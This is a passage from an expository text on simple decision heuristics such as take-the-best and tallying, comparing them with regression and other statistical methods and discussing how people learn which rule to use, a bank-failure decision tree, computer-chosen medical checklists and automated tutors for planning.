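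In many comparisons the choice of rule makes no difference. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. When that happens, take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum choose the same option, as long as they agree on which way each cue points. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, looked for dominance in 51 real data sets. On average, one option dominated the other, or the two were identical, in 25 per cent of pairs. The figure rose to 51 per cent when Şimşek reduced every cue to high or low.

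A weaker relation, cumulative dominance, is more common. Suppose one pile of coins has three dollars and one half-dollar, and another has one dollar and two half-dollars. The first pile has fewer half-dollars, so it does not dominate the second. But it has more dollars (3 against 1) and more coins in total (4 against 3), so anyone who knows that a dollar is worth more than a half-dollar can tell that the first pile is worth more. Counting both kinds of dominance, Şimşek found that knowing the order of the weights was enough to decide 58 per cent of comparisons on average, or 87 per cent with high-or-low cues. This helps to explain why such different methods differ by only a few points.

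On average, only 17 per cent of the weighted sums that Şimşek fitted to high-or-low cues had steep weights in the strict sense. Even so, the first cue on which two options differed gave the same answer as the full weighted sum in 93 per cent of comparisons using those cues.

Overlapping cues make regression weights unstable in small samples. If large flats nearly always have more rooms, regression may give most of the weight to floor area in one sample and to the number of rooms in the next. Take-the-best uses only one of the two cues. Tallying counts both, so it gives the size of the flat double weight. These differences may explain why some researchers report that tallying benefits from correlated cues and others that it needs cues with little overlap. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth compared equal weights with regression and found that correlation helped equal weights. Overlap is more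 likely to be a handicap when tallying is compared with a rule that uses one cue.

The number of cues matters as well as the number of past cases. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce if there are no more cues than the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, which means at most six cues for 100 options. In most small environments with scarce information, take-the-best is more accurate than tallying. Adding cues helps tallying more than it helps take-the-best, because one misleading cue matters less when many others outvote it.

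Few past cases favour tallying most of all, because people can learn which way a cue points very quickly. Suppose a cue is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who has seen a single case has an 80 per cent chance of inferring its direction correctly, and so will be right on the next case with probability

$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2=0.68$$

After three cases the probability is about 74 per cent, and it cannot exceed 80 per cent. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, show that one informative case is enough to reach at least 83 per cent of the maximum accuracy a cue can provide. In their tests on 63 data sets, tallying was clearly the most accurate method when there were very few cases to learn from.

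### Stronger statistical methods

The main objection to the 1999 test is that ordinary regression is an easy method to beat when data are scarce. It has no protection against overfitting, and statisticians have long had better tools. Regularized regression, for example, chooses the weights *w* that minimize

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\theta\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part measures how badly the weights fit the past cases. The second is a penalty for large weights, and θ sets its strength. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ makes the weights less sensitive to the sample, so variance falls and bias rises.

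A similar compromise would help Sam predict heating bills. A guess halfway between the city average and the neighbours' average has half the bias of the fixed guess and a quarter of the variance of the neighbours' average. Its expected squared error is 981 with four neighbours, 950 with nine and 934 with 25. In each case that is lower than the error of either original method, even with four neighbours, when ignoring the neighbours' bills was better than relying on them completely.

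Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, made this argument in general form. The penalty in regularized regression is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that the weights are close to zero, and a heavier penalty means a stronger prior. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that one already knows which way each cue points. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios matter for choosing between two options, so in the limit the model weights every cue equally, which is tallying. In a second model, the prior suppresses information about the overlap between cues. Its limit is take-the-best or tallying, depending on how one combines the results. Both heuristics are therefore Bayesian methods with a prior so strong that evidence cannot change it.

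Parpart and colleagues then tried priors of every strength on the 20 data sets from the 1999 test. A prior of intermediate strength did best in all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. Ordinary regression also did better than tallying when both were given the direction of each cue in advance. Much of tallying's earlier advantage had come from regression sometimes getting a direction wrong. In the data on house prices, take-the-best was more accurate than regression after 20 training cases but less accurate after 100.

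Parpart and colleagues conclude that it is never optimal to discard information, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the world. This explains convincingly why heuristics work, but it has two limits as a guide to practice. They identified the best prior by its accuracy on the test cases, whereas anyone making a real prediction must choose a prior beforehand, and may choose badly if data are scarce. Their general conclusion also assumes that the Bayesian model correctly describes how the data arise, which nobody can be sure of in a large world.

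Gigerenzer and Brighton base their defence of heuristics on that kind of uncertainty. They argue that a method with no bias would have to start from the true structure of the world, and that simple rules are useful when samples are small and the future may change in unforeseen ways. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this defence. It models an ideal reasoner who is unsure how reliable the cues are, and proves that the reasoner should consider them in order of validity and stop early, much as in take-the-best. If the cues are equally valid, the reasoner should tally them. These theorems about an idealized reasoner do not show how often real problems fit the assumptions.

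The portfolio study is less open to the objection about weak rivals, because its 14 methods included Bayesian ones, which use a prior to limit the influence of the data. Şimşek's study also used a regularized rule, with a penalty chosen from the training data alone. A heuristic that relied on the first differing cue had a median accuracy 96 per cent of that rule's, and almost 100 per cent with high-or-low cues. But the heuristic's cue order came from the regularized rule and was not learned independently. In the worst data set, the heuristic was only about half as accurate as the rule, and so no better than tossing a coin.

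Regularization raised the average accuracy of Şimşek's weighted sums by only about 1 per cent, although in one data set it raised accuracy by 19 per cent. Regularization matters more in smaller samples, however, and each rule had learned from nearly all of the other objects. Reducing cues to high or low, as researchers usually do in these contests, had a larger effect, lowering the regularized rule's accuracy from 79 to 74 per cent. Heuristics may therefore look strong partly because researchers withhold information that a weighted sum could have used.

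Later comparisons put the heuristics slightly behind. Şimşek and Buckmann kept the cues in their original form and trained each method on half of the objects in their 63 data sets. Average accuracy on the other half was:

| Method | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision trees grown by computer | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

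Logistic regression, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, was the most accurate method here even without a penalty for large weights, so the three-point lead that take-the-best had over regression in 1999 does not hold in general. But the most and least accurate methods differed by only about two points. Checking only the best cue, and guessing whenever it did not separate the options, would have led to about 13 more mistakes per 1,000 comparisons than using logistic regression.

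*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) tested heuristics against more powerful methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Across 56 data sets, the heuristics were on average a few percentage points less accurate than the best method. In many of the data sets, though, a heuristic was the most accurate method for at least some training sample sizes. Herzog and Hertwig also see support for heuristics in recent machine learning research, where simple, transparent models can match more complex ones.

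A bank that assesses thousands of loans by computer and has plenty of data has no reason to give up a few points of accuracy. A person who must decide without a computer can't use the best statistical method, and it may be reasonable for her to accept slightly less accuracy in exchange for a rule she can remember. Heuristics and statistical models can also be combined. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, used the same 20 data sets to test models that start from tallying or take-the-best and depart from it as evidence accumulates. With 50 pairs to learn from, these models predicted well no matter how heavily they were penalized for departing from the heuristic, whereas a model that started from weights of zero got worse as its penalty grew. An organization could likewise use a statistical model to find out which cues matter and in what order,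 and then teach its staff the short list.

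## Knowing which simple rule to use

The main objection to teaching heuristics is that each one helps only in situations that suit it, so a person who has learned several must also know when to use each. Take-the-best and tallying gave opposite answers for the flats on Elm Street and Oak Street, and Sam could not tell from the rules themselves which to trust.

Suppose Sam learned to compare heating bills in a town where the type of glazing points to the dearer flat 90 per cent of the time, while two other cues, the floor and the direction the flat faces, each do so 60 per cent of the time. To keep the sums simple, let the flats always differ on all three cues, and let the cues err independently. Take-the-best uses only the glazing, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. Tallying follows the majority of the cues, and it is right with probability

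$$0.9\times(1-0.4^2)+0.1\times 0.6^2\approx 0.79$$

Sam sensibly adopts take-the-best, then moves to a city where each of the three cues is right 80 per cent of the time. Take-the-best is now right 80 per cent of the time, and tallying would be right with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2\approx 0.90$$

By keeping the old rule, Sam makes about 20 mistakes in 100 comparisons instead of 10. Sam may never find out, because a rule that is right four times in five still seems to work, and tenants rarely see the heating bills of flats they turned down.

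Beach and Mitchell suggested in 1978 that people compare strategies before choosing one, weighing each strategy's chance of success against the resources it requires. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that people would then have to put money, accuracy, time and effort on a single scale. They would also need a strategy for making the comparison, another for choosing that strategy, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, add that a full comparison would usually take much longer than using the most accurate strategy. Researchers also disagree about how much effort different strategies take. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, reviewed their own experiments and questioned the usual claim that weighing all the cues takes more mental effort than relying on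 a few.

### Learning from results

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL* (short for "strategy selection learning"), proposed that people learn which strategies have paid off, without any such comparison. In their theory, a person has an expectancy *q* for each strategy, which works like a running score. The chance of using strategy *i* on trial *t* is its share of the total:

$$p_t(i)=\frac{q_t(i)}{\sum_j q_t(j)}$$

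After each trial, the payoff *r* goes to the strategy that the person used:

$$q_{t+1}(i)=q_t(i)+I_t(i)\,r_t(i)$$

Here *I* is 1 for that strategy and 0 for the others. The starting score is the payoff for a correct answer, multiplied by the person's initial preference for the strategy (the preferences add up to 1) and by a number *w* that sets how slowly the person learns.

Suppose Sam earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 1 point for each cue looked up. Take-the-best needs two cues here and the weighted sum needs six, so a correct answer nets Sam 8 points with take-the-best and 4 with the weighted sum. If *w* is 2 and Sam starts with preferences of 0.4 and 0.6, the starting scores are 8 and 12.

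| Trial | Strategy and result | Score of take-the-best | Score of weighted sum | Chance of take-the-best next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 1 | Weighted sum, correct, +4 | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| 2 | Take-the-best, correct, +8 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 3 | Take-the-best, correct, +8 | 24 | 16 | 60% |

Trial 1 made Sam less likely to use the more profitable rule, because any gain raises the score of the strategy that earned it. The scores are also totals, not averages, so a strategy with a long record of success is hard to displace. If Sam won 8 points with take-the-best another 80 times in a row, the scores would be 664 and 16. Sam would then try the weighted sum only about 2 per cent of the time, and would have few chances to discover that it had become the better choice.

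In 2003 Newell, Weston and Shanks tested whether people adopt take-the-best when it is profitable. In Rieskamp's account, 24 people predicted 180 times which of two shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for each correct answer and could buy up to six cues at 1 penny each. Buying all six left a profit of at most 1 penny per prediction, while guessing without buying any earned 3.5 pence on average.

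The experimenters classified people by their behaviour in the last 60 rounds, after everyone had received 120 rounds of feedback and had twice seen the cues ranked by validity. Even so, only 11 of the 24 had probably settled on take-the-best. Nine were weighing several cues, and four seemed to be answering roughly at random. When Rieskamp fitted the learning theory to all 180 rounds, he estimated that 14 people had initially preferred to weigh all the cues, even though simple arithmetic would have shown that doing so could not be profitable. Many of them learned to do better, but slowly. Take-the-best had the advantage here largely because information was expensive, so the experiment does not show whether people can recognize an environment in which it is more accurate.

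### Keeping a rule too long

Bröder and Schiffer (2006) had 120 people choose among three shares described by four cues. Each piece of information they looked up cut their gain by 4 per cent. Take-the-best earned more in one environment, and weighing the cues together earned more in the other. After 80 choices, the researchers moved half of the people to the other environment without interrupting the task. The table shows how many people used the better strategy in the last 80 choices, according to Rieskamp's reanalysis.

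| Better strategy in first 80 choices | Better strategy in last 80 choices | People using the better strategy in last 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Weighing cues | Weighing cues | 70% |
| Weighing cues | Take-the-best | 65% |
| Take-the-best | Weighing cues | 27% |

Most people who had learned take-the-best kept using it after it stopped being the better strategy. Bröder and Schiffer, who counted more ways of weighing cues, found no switch from weighing cues to take-the-best either. They thought people deliberate when a task is new and then settle into a routine. Rieskamp replies that gradual learning can explain both halves of the experiment, since people who have done well with one strategy seldom try another. He calculated that, under this theory, people would have become more likely to weigh cues than to use take-the-best only about 100 rounds after the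 experiment ended. People adapted somewhat faster than he calculated.

These percentages probably overstate how rigid people were. Each person was classified by the strategy that matched more of their 80 choices, so someone who switched late counted as not having switched. The result should still worry anyone who teaches heuristics by drill, because these people failed to notice that a rule had stopped applying even though they saw the outcome of every choice, and feedback outside a laboratory is often slower or absent. Students of statistics have a related difficulty, since they often don't notice that a rule applies in the first place.

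### Choosing by the features of a problem

In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, people learn which strategy works best on average in an environment. Lieder and Griffiths argue that people can do better, by learning which features of a problem favour each strategy. In their model, a person estimates the value of using strategy *s* on a problem from features *f*, such as its length:

$$V(s)=\sum_k w^{R}_{k,s}f_k-\gamma\sum_k w^{T}_{k,s}f_k$$

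The first sum predicts the reward, the second predicts how long the strategy will take, and γ is the value of a unit of time. The person learns the weights *w* from experience. The estimate takes only a few multiplications and additions, so the person can choose a strategy without first comparing strategies for making that choice, and so on endlessly.

To test the idea, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. In cocktail sort, people go back and forth through the list and swap neighbours that are in the wrong order. In merge sort, they combine short sorted lists into longer ones. According to the timing formulas the researchers estimated, cocktail sort would take roughly 17 minutes on a list of 64 numbers in reverse order, and merge sort about 7. If only one number were out of place, cocktail sort would take about a minute, and merge sort would still take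 about 7.

After practising on 11 lists, people saw 18 new ones and chose between merge sort and cocktail sort for each, knowing that they would have to sort one of the lists with the method they had chosen. They chose merge sort for 82 per cent of the long reversed lists, where it was faster, but for only 30 per cent of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27 per cent of the short ones, where it was slower. 83 per cent of the people favoured each method where it worked better. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so someone who had learned only which method was better on average would have chosen cocktail sort for the reversed lists too.

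People can also adjust without feedback. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 1988 experiment in which Payne, Bettman and Johnson mixed four kinds of gambles at random. People concentrated more on the most probable outcome when they had only 15 seconds, and when that outcome was much more probable than the others. Both adjustments make sense, and people made them from one gamble to the next.

This is encouraging for teachers, but the problems were unusually easy to tell apart. Lieder and Griffiths chose sorting partly because the features that matter, such as whether a list is long or in reverse order, are easy to detect. The conditions that favour take-the-best or tallying, such as how much the cues differ in validity, are statistics of many past cases, so Sam cannot see them by looking at two flats.

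### When finding the rule is the hard part

Supporters of heuristics often say that people have an adaptive toolbox, a stock of simple rules that evolution, culture or learning has fitted to their surroundings. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, asked how hard it would be to assemble one. They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with certain events present and certain actions that would be good enough. A toolbox is a set of fast-and-frugal trees, which ask one question at a time and can end in a decision after each, together with another such tree that selects among them. Its ecological rationality is

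$$er=\frac{\text{situations in which it selects a satisfactory action}}{\text{all situations}}$$

The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given score. With 40 events and 10 actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes. A huge number of options does not by itself make a search hard, so Rich and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for finding toolboxes would also solve a hard puzzle about networks. Inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard.

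A flood warden's problem illustrates the link. Each village has an alarm that sounds if there is a flood there or in a neighbouring village. The warden wants a rule that checks only a limited number of alarms, never misses a flood and never evacuates anyone needlessly. If the limit is five alarms, such a rule exists only if some five villages between them border all the others. A computer can find out by trying every group of five. But if the limit grows with the map, to 50 alarms for 200 villages for example, there are far too many groups to try. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every map and every limit, although anyone can check the alarms once they know which ones matter.

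The problem stays hard even when the required score is low, because the proof covers any score above zero. It also stays hard if a good toolbox is certain to exist, or if the environment changes one small step at a time, because a small change can force a complete rebuild of the toolbox. The same is true if the toolbox contains only one heuristic, or if it contains many trivial ones that each always recommend one fixed action, in which case all the difficulty lies in selecting among them.

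Critics' objection that normative training demands too much can therefore also be made against heuristics. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had used NP-hardness to reject models of thought based on Bayesian networks. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to resource-rational strategies, those with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and thought they require. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people pick such strategies with another simple heuristic, but evolution or learning would still have to find that heuristic. By contrast, Rich and colleagues conclude that a mind that maximized expected utility would be tractable to evolve, though impossible to run in any reasonable time.

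Rich and colleagues object that researchers who show people using heuristics well pick the successful examples, matching a rule to a task in which it works. Guessing that the more famous tennis player will win is a good rule because famous players tend to win more often, but this does not explain how anyone would find the rule among all the others.

Like the theorem about Bayesian networks, theirs concerns only the worst case. Rich and colleagues accept that hard cases may be rare, and they want supporters of the toolbox to specify which features of real environments make the search easier. The result also matters less for a narrow task. Four cues, for example, have only 24 possible orders, and a computer can test them all in an instant. It is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to teach people a general set of heuristics for life.

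### Leaving the search to others

People need not find every rule on their own. *The roots of rationality* lists individual learning, market selection and cultural evolution among the processes by which behaviour adapts. A new manager can learn from colleagues, without checking the records, that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months is probably gone. Sharing rules spreads the work of finding them over many people and years, but the theorem still applies, because it covers any process of adaptation. People may also keep following a rule out of custom after it stops working. If the company starts selling goods that people replace every two years, managers who use the nine-month rule will write off loyal customers.

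A designer can instead use data and a computer to do the search once for a decision that many people face. Becker and colleagues grant that people generally cannot work out the resource-rational strategy for a new decision, and that doing so would be harder than computing the best decision itself. But they point out that people can carry out many such strategies with little effort after learning them. Someone given a rule made for choosing a mortgage only has to recognize that she is choosing a mortgage, rather than select the rule from a toolbox.

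The designer must still say where the rule applies. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (Bornmann and Marewski, 2019) gives the example of a decision tree that doctors use to send patients to a coronary care unit. Its designers have to specify the patient population, because the results depend on how common heart disease is. Suppose such a tree picks out 90 per cent of the patients who need the unit and wrongly picks 20 per cent of the rest. In a hospital where 30 per cent of patients need the unit, about two-thirds of those sent there need it. In a clinic where only 3 per cent need it, the figure is about 12 per cent, so most of the patients sent to the unit should be elsewhere, even though every doctor has followed the tree correctly.

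## Decision aids written by hand and found by computer

The tree for sending patients to a coronary care unit is a fast-and-frugal tree, which means that every question can lead to a decision. Aikman and colleagues (2021), in *Simplicity versus complexity in financial regulation*, describe a 1997 version with three questions. The doctor first checks whether the ST segment, a section of the electrocardiogram, is elevated, and sends the patient to intensive care if it is. If not, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main symptom, and sends the patient to normal care if it isn't. If it is, the doctor checks for other symptoms from a short list, and sends the patient to intensive care if there are any and to normal care if there are none.

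A fast-and-frugal tree with *n* yes-or-no questions has *n* + 1 endings, while a full tree, which branches at every answer, has 2ⁿ. With ten questions, that is 11 endings compared with 1,024. A doctor can therefore memorize the fast-and-frugal tree, and in many cases she can decide without asking every question.

### A tree for failing banks

Aikman and colleagues built a similar tree for bank supervisors. They used data from the end of 2006 on 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed over the next three years. Very few banks formally defaulted, because governments stepped in, so the researchers had to use some judgment about which ones had failed. They tested 11 cues separately, found the cut-off at which each best separated failures from survivors, and chose four of the five best cues for the tree. They then decided the order and the exits by economic reasoning:

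1. **Leverage ratio:** core capital as a share of total assets. Below 4.1 per cent, the bank gets a red flag. Otherwise, go on.
2. **Market-based capital ratio:** the bank's stock-market value as a share of its assets, with safer assets counting for less. Below 16.8 per cent, it gets a red flag. Otherwise, go on.
3. **Wholesale funding:** money borrowed from financial institutions and markets, which can disappear faster than ordinary savings. Below 177 billion dollars, the bank gets a green flag. Otherwise, go on.
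4. **Loan-to-deposit ratio:** loans to customers divided by customers' deposits. Below 1.4, it gets a green flag. Otherwise, it gets a red one.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent, so it gets a red flag at the first question. Its market-based capital ratio and loan-to-deposit ratio both looked healthy. A regression would have weighed these against the low leverage ratio and might have produced a weaker warning. UBS later needed extensive help from the Swiss authorities.

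The tree wrongly gives the American bank Wachovia a green flag. Wachovia passes the first two questions, with ratios of 5.6 and 20.4 per cent. It has too much wholesale funding to get a green flag at the third question, but gets one at the last because its loan-to-deposit ratio is 1.21. Wachovia collapsed partly because of its subprime mortgages, which none of the tree's questions cover.

### Misses and false alarms

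Aikman and colleagues report that their tree flags 82 per cent of failing banks (its sensitivity) and clears 50 per cent of surviving banks (its specificity).

If a supervisor uses the tree in calmer times on 100 banks, 10 of which will fail, about 8 of those 10 will get red flags, but so will 45 of the 90 sound banks. Only 15 per cent of the banks with red flags will fail. In the original sample, where more than a third of the banks failed, about half of the red flags were correct. The tree is still of some use in calm times, because only about two of the 47 banks with green flags will fail, and the supervisor can look more closely at the other 53.

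A designer can change the balance between misses and false alarms by moving an exit, without changing any cue or cut-off. At the third question, a bank with little wholesale funding gets a green flag, and a bank with a lot gets a red flag only if its loan-to-deposit ratio is also high. Aikman and colleagues note that a more cautious regulator could put a red exit there instead. Heavy wholesale funding would then be enough for a red flag, and a bank with little wholesale funding would get one if its loan-to-deposit ratio was high. This version would catch Wachovia and every failure that the original catches, but it would also flag every sound bank with either weakness.

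Moving the first exit has the opposite effect. If a leverage ratio above 4.1 per cent were enough for a green flag, only banks with low ratios could get a red flag, so there would be fewer false alarms. But UBS would go on to the later questions and get a green flag because of its other ratios. With four questions, there are 2³ = 8 ways to arrange the exits.

Removing a question also changes the balance. The table applies three rules that Aikman and colleagues tested to the same imaginary 100 banks.

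| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Failing banks flagged (of 10) | Sound banks flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 65% | 7.4 | 31.5 |
| Tree with four questions | 82% | 50% | 8.2 | 45 |
| Tree without wholesale funding | 87% | 37% | 8.7 | 56.7 |

If the two error rates count equally, the leverage ratio alone does slightly better than either tree. The four-question tree catches 0.8 more failures per 100 banks than the ratio but raises 13.5 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed failure is at least 17 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible when a false alarm leads to some extra scrutiny and a miss means a bank collapses. Aikman and colleagues add that relying on one number would lead supervisors to overlook other dangers and make the rule easier for banks to exploit.

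These figures overstate the tree's performance, because its cut-offs came from the same banks. In a fairer test, the researchers set the cut-offs on a random 70 per cent of the banks and tried them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. Trees built by an algorithm did about as well as logistic regression. The regression did better with all four cues, and the trees did better when wholesale funding was left out. The tree based on economic reasoning did slightly better than the algorithm's trees.

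Even this was not a real forecast, because the researchers had chosen the cues by how well they worked across all the banks, and every bank had been through the same crisis. The next crisis may have other causes. The leverage ratio was a poorer guide for American banks, which were already subject to a rule on it. If supervisors everywhere adopted the tree, banks would have reason to keep their ratios just on the safe side of each cut-off, and the cues could lose much of their value. Aikman and colleagues offer the tree only as an illustration and want supervisors to combine any such aid with judgment.

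### A checklist chosen by computer

Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, left more of the design to a computer. One of their checklists predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days if at least three of these six items apply:

- one or more admissions in the past year
- 14 or more bed days
- a stay of 8 days or longer
- chronic or uncontrolled pain
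- mood problems in the past five years
- substance abuse in the past month

This is tallying with a cut-off, so a nurse can stop as soon as she has ticked three.

To choose the items, the computer looks for the checklist that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i\neq\hat y_i]+\varepsilon_N N+\varepsilon_M M$$

The sum counts the past patients for whom the prediction ŷ differs from what happened, *y*. *N* is the number of items on the list, and *M* is the number that must apply. The two penalties ε are so small that they only break ties, in favour of the shorter list. There are more than 600 million ways to pick six items from about 90 candidates, so the computer uses integer programming, which can rule out large groups of lists without trying each one. It had up to an hour for each problem, and for readmission it could not prove in that time that no better list exists.

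The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions for new patients in four of the seven problems Zhang and colleagues studied. Rounded regression is an older way to make checklists, in which a designer fits a regression and then weights the selected items equally. XGBoost is a program that combines many decision trees.

| What the aid predicts | Computer-chosen checklist | Rounded regression | Regularized regression | XGBoost |
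|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 33.9% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Heart disease | 16.7% | 16.1% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Death in hospital | 29.2% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 28.0% |
| Death after treatment for kidney failure | 33.8% | 37.9% | 30.9% | 25.3% |

For readmission and heart disease, the checklist is about as good as the complex methods. For the two kinds of death, a hospital that chose the checklist over the best method would make 4 to 8 more mistakes per 100 patients. The elaborate search helped with those two problems and made almost no difference to the others.

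An error of 34 per cent for readmission is hard to interpret without knowing how common readmission is. Zhang and colleagues had repeated the records of readmitted patients until there were as many as for the other patients, so guessing would have been wrong half the time. The sizes of the data sets imply that only about 14 per cent of the real patients had been readmitted. If the checklist is equally accurate for both groups, a nurse who used it on 100 patients from the original population would flag about 9 of the 14 who will return and 29 of the 86 who won't. Predicting that nobody would return would produce fewer errors, but wouldn't help the nurse decide whom to telephone after discharge.

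A computer search also lets the designer impose conditions that are hard to meet by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that the false alarm rate of a kidney checklist differed by 54.5 percentage points between Black women and White men. When they repeated the search with limits on such differences, the gap shrank to 30.6 points, but there were slightly more false alarms overall. They also shortened a 20-question screening form for post-traumatic stress disorder to eight questions. The short form gave the same result as the full one for 91 per cent of new patients.

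None of this shows that people decide better with these aids. The tests of the bank tree and the checklist used past records, with no supervisor or nurse making a decision. A hospital would also need to know how accurately its nurses predict readmission without the checklist, how often they would follow it, and whether they would overrule it in the right cases. If they already predicted correctly for 70 per cent of the same patients, always following the checklist would make their predictions slightly less accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn against adopting a checklist merely because it is easy to understand, and call for studies with real users.

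### Planning as buying information

Trees and checklists suit people who must sort cases by known facts. In other decisions, people mainly have to choose what to find out and when to stop looking. Sam could spend weeks comparing flats and learn much that would make no difference to the choice.

The psychologist Falk Lieder and his colleagues use computers to find good strategies for such problems. They accept the objection that normative rules demand too much calculation, but they also think that finding good heuristics by hand is slow and unreliable. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, state the aim as a formula for the quality of a strategy *h* in an environment *e*:

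$$RR(h,e)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid h,e]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N\mid h,e]$$

*R* is the reward from the final choice, *N* is the number of steps of thinking or looking things up, and λ is the penalty for each step. A resource-rational strategy is one with the highest possible score.

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, applied this idea to a computer game. The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps and collects a reward, positive or negative, at each step. The web has three branches that each fork before the end, so there are six routes. The first reward is –4, –2, 2 or 4 dollars of play money, the second is –8, –4, 4 or 8, and the last is –48, –24, 24 or 48, with the four values at each step equally likely. The rewards are hidden, and revealing one costs 1 dollar.

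The table compares three ways to plan.

| What the player looks at | Average reward | Average cost of looking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First locations, until one shows 4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| All 12 locations | 45.3 | 12.0 | 33.3 |
| Final locations, until one shows 48 | 43.0 | 3.3 | 39.7 |

The short-sighted player barely earns back the cost of looking. A player who looks at everything always chooses the best route, but pays 8.7 dollars more for looking than the player who looks only at the ends, and collects only 2.3 dollars more in reward.

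Looking at the ends first is close to the strategy that the computer found. The computer treats planning as a game in which each position is a state of knowledge and each move is either a look at one location or a decision to stop. It works backwards from the positions where nothing remains to be discovered, and gives every move a value:

$$Q(b,c)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(b,c,b')+\max_{c'}Q(b',c')\big]$$

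*b* is what the player knows now, *c* is the move, and *b′* is what the player will know afterwards. *r* is minus 1 dollar if the player looks at a location. If the player stops, *r* is the expected reward of the route that seems best, and there are no further moves. The resource-rational player always makes the move with the highest value. In this game, that means checking the ends of the routes first, stopping at once if one of them shows 48, and looking at earlier locations only to break a tie.

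### Learning the strategy from a tutor

Callaway and colleagues built an automated tutor that teaches this strategy by giving feedback on how people plan. After each move, the program calculates how much worse it was than the best available one:

$$\text{loss}(b,c)=\max_{c'}Q(b,c')-Q(b,c)$$

A player who makes a mistake sees which move would have been better and has to wait two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss. A player who sets off without looking at anything has to wait 42 seconds.

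In each experiment, some people practised for ten rounds with the tutor. Others were told only whether they had moved the spider in the right direction, or got no feedback. Everyone then took a test without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing routes at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or of a close approximation where nobody could compute the best one.

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on direction | No feedback |
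|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Longer flight-planning game | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Flight-planning game a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Game with equal rewards at every step | 77 | 63 | 59 |
| Planning a road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The first four results are good evidence that people had learned something they could use on their own. In the first test, those who had practised with the tutor began with a final location in 98 per cent of rounds, compared with about 65 per cent in the other groups. The benefit also lasted a day, the longest delay Callaway and colleagues tested.

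The road trip was the only test that looked quite different from the training. People typed the names of cities into a search engine to find cheap hotels. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, and hotel prices varied most in those cities. People trained by the tutor did better than those who had practised without feedback, but not significantly better than those who had feedback on direction. The tutor's group checked an airport city first in only 46 per cent of rounds, compared with 39 per cent in each of the other two groups. Yet just before the test, the experimenters had given people a hint they would not get in ordinary life, by asking them to describe how their lesson could help them plan a road trip.

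A further experiment tested the delays and the information about better moves separately and together. On the original game, people who had both scored 88, compared with 76 for people with no feedback. People who had only the delays scored 78, and those who had only the information scored 72, neither of which was significantly different from no feedback. Showing people the right move after each mistake apparently helped only when the mistake was also followed by a delay.

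The tutor did not teach people when to use the strategy. When Callaway and colleagues moved people to an environment where planning from the end had no special advantage, they kept planning that way. People who had learned take-the-best in Bröder and Schiffer's experiment also kept using it for too long. Callaway and colleagues think designers should solve this problem before offering such tutors to the public.

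### From a computed strategy to written instructions

An aid that people can read while they decide avoids much of the difficulty with transfer. Becker and colleagues developed a way to write such aids largely by computer, in five steps:

1. A researcher models the decision as a game like the one with the spider.
2. The computer finds a resource-rational strategy, or a good approximation.
3. A second program studies examples of the strategy in use and describes it as a logical formula that says which look-ups are allowed.
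4. A third program turns the formula into an ordered procedure with a rule for stopping, and removes conditions that do not help to describe the strategy.
5. A dictionary replaces the technical terms with everyday words.

For the spider game, the procedure is to keep checking hidden final locations until one shows the highest possible reward or none are left. It is simpler than the full strategy because it leaves out the rule for breaking ties. With a different dictionary, the same procedure becomes advice to look up the most distant hotels first and stop on finding the lowest possible price. The researchers still had to write the model and the dictionary, and they tested several wordings in pilot studies to see which one people followed most closely.

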